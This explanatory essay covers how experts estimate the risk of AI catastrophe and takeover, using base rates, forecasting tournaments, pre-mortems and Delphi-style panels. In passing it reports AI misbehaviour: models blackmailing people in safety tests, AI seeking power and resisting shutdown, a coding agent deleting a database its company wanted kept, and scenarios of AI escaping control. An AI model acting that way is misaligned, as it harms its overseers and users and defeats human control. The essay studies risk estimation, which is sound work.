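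If an expert's only reason for a low estimate is "that is science fiction", the gap between the estimate and the reference class suggests absurdity bias, because the expert has described how the idea sounds rather than how AI differs from the class. A high estimate suggests fiction anchoring if the expert can support it only with a vivid story about how the machines would win. Neither answer proves bias, since some people have good reasons but express them badly, so it is worth asking again.

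### Four classes and four answers

The figures in this table are illustrative, though the ones for animals are close to published estimates.

| Reference class | Record | Base rate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Major technologies | 50 technologies, no human extinction | 1.9% per technology |
| Mammal species | One extinction per million species-years | 0.01% per century |
| Large animals that met a more capable species | Half the species died out after humans arrived | 50% per meeting |
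| Prophecies of doom | 1,000 prophecies, none fulfilled | 0.1% per prophecy |

The raw rate for technologies is 0 out of 50, which would make extinction impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no extinctions in 50 cases, Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1) / (n + 2) for s extinctions in n cases, gives 1/52, or 1.9%. The rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the record. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a collection of base rates for AI disasters, instead uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. This changes the formula to (s + ½) / (n + 1) and roughly halves the answer, to 1.0%. The number of cases matters even more. With no extinctions, the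 Jeffreys formula gives about 6% for seven threatening inventions and about 0.6% for 80. Freitas-Groff's own results covered about the same range because he tried several definitions of a threatening invention.

A typical mammal species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, or about 1 in 10,000 over a century. That rate may be too high for people, who live almost everywhere and build shelters, while most mammals live in a few places and don't. But it may be too low for AI risk, because few of those mammals faced anything that was trying to outwit them.

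The records for technologies and prophecies cannot include a case that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, discuss this gap, which researchers call an anthropic shadow. A record without human extinction is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The records for other animals are better in this respect, because people survived to count the losses.

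Prophecies are also the reference class closest to the absurdity heuristic. A warning from Hinton may share its conclusion with a sermon about the end of the world, but he argues for it differently, and someone who classes it as a prophecy has mostly noticed the conclusion. Still, many people have felt certain that the world was about to end, so the feeling of certainty is very weak evidence.

Freitas-Groff recommends working in odds when adding arguments to a base rate, which also shows how strong the arguments must be to explain a gap. A worried expert who starts from the 1.9% for technologies and ends at 60% has multiplied the odds by about 77, while a sceptic who starts from the same figure and ends at 0.01% has divided them by about 200. To justify these changes, the worried expert's reasons would have to be about 77 times as likely to hold if AI is going to cause extinction as if it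 isn't, and the sceptic's about 200 times as likely to hold if it isn't as if it is. Few single arguments about an untested technology are that strong. Three independent arguments of just over four to one would be enough for the worried expert, but arguments about AI are seldom independent. For instance, "it will seek power" and "it will resist shutdown" both depend on the system having long-term goals.

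Each of them could also avoid justifying a large adjustment by choosing a different reference class. Going from the 50% rate for large animals to 60% multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the sceptic's 0.01% is exactly the rate for mammals, so it requires no adjustment.

### Which class does AI belong to?

Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no rule determines which one to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. A life insurer faces it when a smoker who runs marathons applies for a policy. Smokers tend to die earlier than average and runners later, and the insurer has few records of people who are both.

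Freitas-Groff's figures for large animals show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of reference class, even when the extinction data stay the same. About half of the species died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average therefore falls to about 6% if the class is "arrival of a great ape", and to 0.1% if it is "arrival of a primate", which includes about 450 species.

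In the 2005 discussion, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an invention instead of looking at how long similar inventions took. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to repeated draws from the same process. Anything looser is an analogy, and people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

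Hanson answered that people can do statistics on any set of cases, and that they shouldn't "let the best be the enemy of the good". He thought the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He compared crude outside views to simple linear models, which often beat human intuition even though the world isn't linear.

Hanson is right that reference classes work for tasks that people repeat. Students do their Christmas shopping every December, so last year's date is a good guide. That doesn't show that reference classes work for something that has never happened. A useful rule of thumb is to ask whether AI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. Steam engines, vaccines and nuclear reactors don't make plans, though they have so little else in common that AI might seem to fit among them easily. The risk argument is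 about whether that difference matters, so an expert deciding whether AI belongs in the class must make the judgement that the class was supposed to replace.

Disputes about which reference class a case belongs to can go on indefinitely. Yudkowsky named them "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Someone had told him to dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because it belonged with "beliefs in coming of a new world", whose success rate was allegedly 0%. Hanson put the same idea in a different class and got a rather different prediction. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes the game as one side insisting that an example belongs in the class and the other denying it.

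The term "outside view" has also become loose. People use it for extrapolating a trend, for deferring to experts, and sometimes for distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. That last use is the absurdity heuristic. Calling it the outside view makes it sound more respectable, but the shopping experiment does not support it. An expert who appeals to the outside view should therefore name the reference class and the rate.

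Freitas-Groff thinks the "reference class tennis" objection is informative but does not defeat the method, because some classes are more plausible than others and a list of classes shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. His ways of combining classes put the chance of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and most of the classes did not support a chance above 50%. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that such an AI would control were much higher, from 5% to 60%. The comparisons therefore give more support to an expert who fears a takeover than to one who fears extinction. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and he chose the weights by judgement. He gave the most weight to the comparison with intelligent species, which is also the favourite of experts who are worried about AI.

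People who use the same method can still reach very different numbers. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would escape, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Base rates in the 2022 tournament

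The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how forecasters use base rates in practice. Superforecasters usually start from one and adjust. From June to October 2022, the participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
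| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figures come from only about 30 people, since most of the tournament's 89 experts specialised in other risks.

Neither group's median for extinction by 2100 looks strange beside the illustrative classes. The odds implied by the superforecasters' 0.38% are about a fifth of those implied by the 1.9% for technologies, and the odds implied by the experts' 3% are about 1.6 times as high. Ordinary arguments could justify either difference. The check is more useful for individual forecasters at the extremes and for the superforecasters' 2030 figure of one in a million. Over about eight years, that is roughly an eighth of the rate at which typical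 mammal species die out. An easy justification for such a low figure is that killing almost everyone by 2030 would be extremely difficult.

The difficulty of killing everyone was among the superforecasters' and experts' main arguments for low estimates. Some teams pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. One team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI would also have no reason to exterminate. The comparison groups humanity with animals that have done well alongside a more capable species, and leaves out the large animals that haven't. It also counts only against extinction, since an AI could leave these people alive and still control the world.

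Both sides appealed to the record of past predictions. Sceptical forecasters cited decades of failed predictions that human-level AI was near, and worried forecasters cited the past few years, when AI progress had beaten forecasts of test scores. Both records were real but covered different kinds of prediction, so choosing between them was another round of reference class tennis.

One forecaster thought AI was making nuclear war more likely, partly because some armed forces might not have taken *The Terminator* and *WarGames* to heart. This treats the films as warnings that generals should have heeded, but the argument that armies are overconfident doesn't depend on them. The same forecaster's team suggested that people might discount the danger because it sounds strange, so at least some participants knew about the absurdity heuristic.

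Most of the arguments on both sides were claims about logistics, regulation, incentives or the speed of progress. Under the check, this counts against simply calling the forecasters biased. But the organisers gave prizes for good written reasons, so the reasons forecasters wrote down may not be the ones they started from.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The top fifth of the AI experts at this task, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the future, the low estimates deserve more weight, but nobody knows whether this holds over such long periods. Someone who is good at guessing what others will find plausible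 may also simply share their sense of what is absurd.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

### How the forecasts turned out

Comparing a project with similar projects can show that a plan left something out, but a more useful way to look for bias is to compare people's earlier estimates with the results, which can show that they lean one way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* made this second comparison in 2025 for the 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and the institute's summary gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

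| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view.

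Absurdity bias would make forecasters miss by more when a result sounded stranger. The olympiad medal fits this pattern, since it probably sounded the strangest and got the lowest probability. But it was also far beyond what AI could do in 2022, which was a good reason to doubt it. The MMLU result fits badly, because a higher score on a multiple-choice test doesn't sound absurd, yet superforecasters gave it only 7.2%.

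Absurdity bias explains the forecasts about climate technology even less well. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air sound at least as odd as a program that passes exams. The median superforecaster expected them to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute they captured 0.01 million. A general reluctance to believe in strange technology would have made the forecasts too low. Ordinary error explains both sets of results more simply. The forecasters underestimated the rate of progress in AI and overestimated it in carbon capture. Their scores can't rule out that some of them found rapid AI progress in particular absurd.

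Forecasts made for 2025 by a different group were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two tests of AI ability, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. From the reasons people gave, Epoch AI guessed that some had failed to extrapolate the trend and many had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, both of which are ordinary mistakes. The improvement since 2022 doesn't show what caused the earlier errors, because seeing rapid progress would both correct an outdated trend and make further progress sound less strange.

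The scoring gives Hanson some support. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For extinction, the no-change rule would be right in every year before extinction happened.

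The chance of extinction depends on more than AI progress, so a better forecast of progress would not settle it. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world about as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the first figures cover only extinction caused by AI, while the second cover extinction from any cause. Even so, the superforecasters' median was about a sixth of the experts' when both groups assumed the same progress, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it.

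More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom would have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so the outcome will again test the two groups' views on progress. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less help. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then, and AI experts gave it 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only 1.003.

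## Pre-mortems and arguing the other side

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the exercise to improve project plans. Unlike looking up base rates, it makes experts ask how an AI catastrophe might happen, so it may help those who have dismissed an AI takeover without thinking about it. But explaining an outcome also tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is.

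### Klein's exercise and the 30% claim

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a short meeting in which the team hears the plan and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too tactful to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the manager then uses it to strengthen the plan. In an earlier version, *The Pre-Mortem* (2003), the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but not its cause.

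In a pre-mortem, people have permission to disagree. In one session about software for military planners, a man who had said nothing during a long meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Experts can do the same with a forecast. A sceptic about AI risk would explain how a catastrophe happened, and a worried expert would explain why AI turned out to be fairly harmless.

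Klein supports the method with a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that imagining an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the 1989 paper counted reasons and did not assess their quality. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible, but the extra reasons could all have been bad.

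A later experiment did assess quality. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, had 64 experienced business people write plans for two small companies, once looking forward and once looking back on the company's success from an imagined future. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward. Two retired planning executives rated the two sets of statements about equally good on average.

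The best evidence for something like Klein's claim is a 2016 study that *The premortem* also describes. Gallop and Bischoff asked teams drawn from 101 programme managers and engineers to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams did a pre-mortem and others brainstormed. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the pre-mortem teams' lists. The scenario came from a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in it. But the study covered only one project, and its engineers knew far more about torpedoes than anyone knows about superintelligence.

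### Lower confidence is not the same as better judgement

Other studies measured people's confidence in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to *The premortem*, the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. Confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group after the students thought of solutions.

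Losing confidence improves people's judgment only if they were overconfident. Most planners probably are, since many projects fail. But nobody knows whether the typical expert is too calm or too worried about AI, and a pre-mortem that assumes a catastrophe would probably raise both groups' estimates of the risk.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students consider a plan for dealing with a computer security breach. Those who imagined the plan failing lost confidence in it, while those who imagined it succeeding did not differ from a control group. Perhaps the students were picturing success by default. If so, a sceptic who already expects a calm future may learn little from explaining how it could come about.

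There is some evidence that pre-mortems improve results as well as attitudes. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, teams drawn from 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a pre-mortem than when they used a standard military procedure. The pre-mortem also produced more reasons for failure than asking for the worst case in one experiment, but not in another.

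The exercise can also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but blamed their failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. An AI developer who imagines a catastrophe may similarly blame a rival company or a careless government, and never examine their own laboratory's methods.

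### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win. Derek Koehler reviewed many such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence, but check the alternatives less carefully, so they overestimate how likely it is.

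Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured the effect and tried to undo it. They recruited 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season and gave them information about the seven teams in one division. Most then explained why the Montreal Expos had won the division, as if the season were over. Some of these fans also did the same for another team. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chances of winning the division.

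| Wins the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining why one team might win raised fans' estimate of its chances by 23 percentage points. Explaining a second plausible winner removed most or all of that increase. It also made fans rate the Philadelphia Phillies more highly, although few had explained a Phillies win. The second explanation seems to have reminded them that other teams could win too.

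Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, barely helped. Fans who struggled to explain it stayed confident in the Expos. A sceptic who finds an AI catastrophe absurd may react the same way, so a pre-mortem may work worst on the people it is meant to help. Letting sceptics choose the version of the catastrophe they find least implausible might work better, as it did for the fans who chose their own team. But sometimes an outcome is hard to explain because it really is unlikely, and the Marlins did finish sixth.

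Knowledge gives some protection. Among the fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos lower estimates.

### When the stories multiply

Experts who imagine several futures in detail can overestimate the probability of all of them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tested political forecasts for two decades, reported this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to imagine different futures for a country in detail, such as Quebec leaving Canada. As support theory predicts, some then gave probabilities that added up to more than one, although only one of the futures could happen. The exercise worsened the estimates of open-minded experts, who draw on many ideas, more than those of experts who explain everything with one big idea.

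A good explanation is also full of details, which make the conjunction fallacy more likely. This is the mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone, as most students did when they rated Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A detail that explains how a catastrophe could happen makes the story easier to believe without making it more probable.

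Asking for numbers of cases can help. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When people were asked how many men out of 100 instead, only 25% made this mistake. An expert who has just written a story about an AI catastrophe could ask how many of 1,000 AI catastrophes would happen that way. The answer will probably be very few, which is a reminder that the story's plausibility is a poor guide to the total risk.

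### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair reduces bias much less than giving them something specific to think about. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments that showed this. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study that contradicts their view, and come away more convinced than before. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to prevent this. It worked much better to have them ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

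The second experiment examined how people test an impression of someone's personality. People who want to know whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask about parties, which gives even a shy person a chance to sound outgoing. Drawing participants' attention to the opposite possibility again reduced this bias more than asking them to be fair.

Considering the opposite can also weaken an anchor. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and a colleague asked people in the car trade to value a used car after hearing someone else's high or low guess. The guess had less influence on those who first had to say what was wrong with it.

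Experts can ask the same kind of question about evidence on AI. A sceptic who calls the blackmail tests contrived should ask whether they would have said so if every model had behaved well. A worried expert who finds the tests convincing should ask whether good behaviour would have convinced them just as much that the models were safe.

### A two-sided exercise for AI risk

These findings suggest having each expert explain both outcomes:

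1. Write down the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2050.
2. Imagine that it is 2050 and this has happened. Spend fifteen minutes explaining how.
3. Imagine instead that it is 2050, no such catastrophe has happened, and the worry now looks mistaken. Spend fifteen minutes explaining why.
4. Write down the probability again.

A random half of the experts should do step 3 before step 2. Another group should do an unrelated task between the two estimates, to measure how much estimates change when experts don't explain anything in between. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a better scenario here than extinction, because someone would still be alive in 2050 to explain what happened.

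In the third step, experts have to explain why the danger was small all along, and they can't answer "we were lucky." If the risk is one in five, the world will probably reach 2050 safely, so a safe outcome wouldn't show that the worry was mistaken. In the second step, they should include at least one cause that people in their own job could have prevented, so that they are less likely to blame everything on others.

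Suppose a sceptical engineer initially puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build a dangerous system, but only a 2% chance that people would then fail to switch it off in time. To explain the catastrophe, she writes that people failed to switch the system off because hospitals and banks had come to depend on it, so every government waited for another to act first. To explain the safe future, she writes that companies learned from small accidents in the 2030s to keep a backup. She still finds the second explanation more likely, but she had never considered that governments might wait for each other, so she raises the 2% to 6%. Her new estimate is 50% × 6%, or 3%.

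She can defend this change because she can say which premise she revised and why. If she had gone from 1% to 3% only because the catastrophe now felt more real, the change would probably be the effect Koehler described.

Her answers alone can't show whether the order mattered, since she did the exercise in only one order. That takes a comparison between groups. Suppose the medians came out like this:

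| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe first, safe future last | 2% | 3% |
| Safe future first, catastrophe last | 2% | 6% |
| Unrelated task | 2% | 2% |

If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the later explanation had more influence, probably because it was fresher in the experts' minds. The reverse pattern would suggest that the first explanation shaped how experts thought about the second. Either way, at least part of the gap between 3% and 6% has nothing to do with AI, and researchers should publish both figures. Both groups ended above 2%, so explaining the two outcomes raised estimates overall. The experts' written reasons may show whether they learned something.

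Even if the order of the arguments makes no difference, the answers could still be biased. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 307 students read about a good firefighter and a bad one, and judged whether taking risks goes with success in the job. Those who explained two possible answers gave about the same estimates in either order, and about the same as students who had explained nothing. But the material had been designed to show no relationship, and the students who had explained nothing still estimated a correlation of 0.32. Explaining both sides had only returned students to the error they would have made anyway. Arguing both sides of AI risk could likewise return a sceptic to absurdity bias, or a worried expert to a fear that came from a film.

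### Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, resembles a long pre-mortem. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain races ahead and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

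Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Anyone writing a story with dates has to say what China does when an American company pulls ahead and why nobody switches the system off, which someone who gives only a probability never has to do. A critic can then point to the step that seems wrong. The forum writer titotal criticized the model behind the dates in this way, arguing that one of its growth curves gave early dates almost regardless of the starting data. The team accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

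The risk is that readers will believe the story because it is vivid. Critics such as Marcus objected that the story depends on many uncertain steps all going as described. The team replied that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also invited people to write competing scenarios. But a story has to be set at a particular time, and many readers will remember the year in the title better than the explanation that it was not a median.

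Like an objection to a film's plot, Marcus's objection is a good reason to doubt the story but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since the same catastrophe might happen in another way. Someone whose risk estimate rises from 10% to 30% after reading the story should be able to say which step now seems more likely, and why.

After *AI 2027*, readers could also read the best case for the other side. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in the same month, is a natural choice. It argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. But it has no characters or plot, so someone who reads both may find *AI 2027* easier to remember, whichever of them is right.

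## Structured elicitation with expert panels

An expert who does these exercises alone won't find out that her colleagues read the question differently, or that one of them has already answered her main objection. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting probability estimates from several experts and combining them. The organisers settle every step in advance, from the wording of the question to the way they average the answers, so outsiders can look for the step that introduced a bias.

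### Four procedures

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Some organisers continue until the experts agree, but "consensus" has meant anything from 51% to 80% agreement (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*). Others stop after a fixed number of rounds and average the final answers.

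*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question, give a private first estimate, and then discuss the results openly with a facilitator. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the experts don't have to agree.

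In the Sheffield framework, the group must produce a single answer. If the experts still disagree after discussion, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would sum up their views. Roger Cooke's method needs no discussion, because the organiser tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the answers of those who do well.

| Procedure | First estimates | Contact between experts | Final answer |
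|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Private | Anonymous summaries and comments | Agreement, or an average of the last round |
| IDEA | Private | Open discussion | Average of second private estimates |
| Sheffield | Private | Open discussion, usually face to face | One answer for the group |
| Cooke | Private | None needed | Average weighted by test scores |

These procedures all include steps to counter anchoring and overconfidence. Most of the evidence for those steps comes from fields such as ecology, medicine and political forecasting, where researchers can often check the answers later.

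### Defining the event

An expert who is asked about an "AI catastrophe" has to imagine the details, and may borrow them from a film. An exact definition, such as "more than 10% of people die within five years", leaves less to imagine and should therefore reduce fiction anchoring. If an expert's estimate changes a lot once she learns the definition, that can also reveal fiction anchoring or absurdity bias in her first answer.

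There is stronger evidence that bad definitions spoil answers than that good definitions remove bias. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led Delphi study that included a question about the welfare of AI systems. The harm scale had no place for harm to an AI, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The organisers left those ratings out of their main charts. The 2025 dispute over the scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also began with a question that people interpreted differently.

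### Private estimates and written reasons

Private first estimates stop experts from anchoring on a colleague's number. Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background material until after the first round, so that experts don't anchor on figures in it. For the same reason, organisers should leave films out of the briefing, though experts may still anchor on films they already remember.

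In the IDEA procedure, experts estimate a probability by giving the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and only then a best guess. A sceptic who would otherwise have just written 0.01% has to consider how high the chance could plausibly be. If her highest figure is 2%, she has revealed a doubt that her best guess would have hidden. If it is also 0.01%, the facilitator can ask which premise makes her so sure. A worried expert also has to name a plausible low figure. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which a similar format made experts less overconfident, but that format was mainly for estimating quantities, not the probability of a single unprecedented event.

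Asking experts for reasons has produced the most direct evidence about absurdity bias. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed whether this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought such a pandemic was impossible, but could now give a reason, which was that public health measures would always stop it.

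Most of these specialists seem to have rejected the idea before they had an argument against it. But Manheim pushed in only one direction, and there was no comparison group. Some of the specialists may have given way to a persistent interviewer, and imagining the disease in detail may have made it seem more likely than it was. A fairer procedure would also press experts who give high estimates to name a fundamental reason why people couldn't prevent the disaster.

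In the AI study, written reasons revealed an objection that may have come from science fiction. The organisers asked about "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". One expert replied that harm would come from human values built into a model, not from any goals of its own. Another answered that this was too human a picture of a goal, and gave the example of a coding agent that, while carrying out a task, deletes part of a database that the company wanted to keep, whatever we call the agent's aim. The second expert thus redirected the objection to a premise that the risk argument actually uses, though the exchange doesn't show that this changed anyone's estimate.

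### Feedback, conformity and anonymity

Feedback can correct either bias if it gives experts an argument they had missed. One participant in the AI study changed their ratings after reading the argument that competition could lead companies to cut corners on safety. But the organisers also showed participants charts of everyone's ratings, which could act as anchors.

Hemming and colleagues report that adding a discussion to an ordinary Delphi process made answers more accurate. But Beard and colleagues warn that some participants may adjust their answers to avoid upsetting an emerging agreement, and that groups sometimes split into hostile camps and move towards the extremes. Agreement can also hide uncertainty. On the early questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and requiring the group to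 settle on one answer might have hidden much of that disagreement.

Organisers could separate persuasion from conformity by showing a random half of the panel only the chart and the other half only the written reasons. Suppose sceptics who see only the chart move from 0.1% to 2%, while those who see only the reasons stay at 0.1%. The sceptics would then be responding to the panel's numbers rather than its arguments. The order of the reasons could matter too. In the AI study, a language model's summary of comments on conflicting goals began with the worried experts and left those who thought AI has no true goals until near the end.

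Anonymity makes it less embarrassing to give a strange-sounding answer. The review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) calls reduced social pressure one of the method's major strengths. Manheim's specialists, for example, refused to be quoted for fear that merely discussing such a pandemic would damage their reputations. But anonymity only affects what experts are willing to report, so it won't change the judgment of an expert who privately finds AI takeover absurd.

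### Weighting experts by test questions

Under Cooke's method, each expert gives a range for every test question, for example one that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. Experts score well if their ranges contain the true answer about that often and are also narrow. Narrowness counts because anyone can capture the true answer by giving an enormous range.

The weights can change the panel's estimate a great deal. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI takeover at 1%, 5% and 40%. Their plain average is about 15%. If the first expert does best on the test and gets 70% of the weight, while the second gets 20% and the third 10%, the average falls to 5.7%. If the first and third experts swap weights, it rises to about 29%.

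Beard and colleagues say that several studies have found weighting experts by their scores on test questions more accurate than plain averaging. The method works best when the test resembles the real question. For example, Soares and colleagues describe researchers who wanted forecasts of antibiotic resistance and tested their experts on ten past resistance rates. Experts can't be tested on past rates of AI takeover because none exist, and it isn't clear that people who forecast AI's exam scores well can also judge whether AI will escape human control.

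The choice of test questions could therefore determine the result. In the 2022 tournament, a test on AI's abilities would have given more weight to the domain experts, and one on hydrogen prices or carbon capture would have given more to the superforecasters. Soares and colleagues also warn that the method may increase the influence of experts who are well informed but biased. For example, an expert could forecast every exam score correctly and still dismiss an AI takeover because it sounds like a film.

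Test questions could be more useful for detecting absurdity bias than for weighting the experts' answers. An organiser could ask about both strange-sounding and ordinary past outcomes, choosing cases obscure enough that experts don't remember what happened. An expert who is well calibrated on the ordinary outcomes but gives the strange ones too little probability has shown absurdity bias, at least on that test. Giving the strange ones too much probability is the opposite error.

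### The MIT-led Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts finishing all three. The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination and cyberattacks, but rated severity only for those in their own areas of expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

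If companies and governments took no new precautions, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
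| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Affordable precautions lowered every estimate, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The estimate for AI pursuing conflicting goals fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

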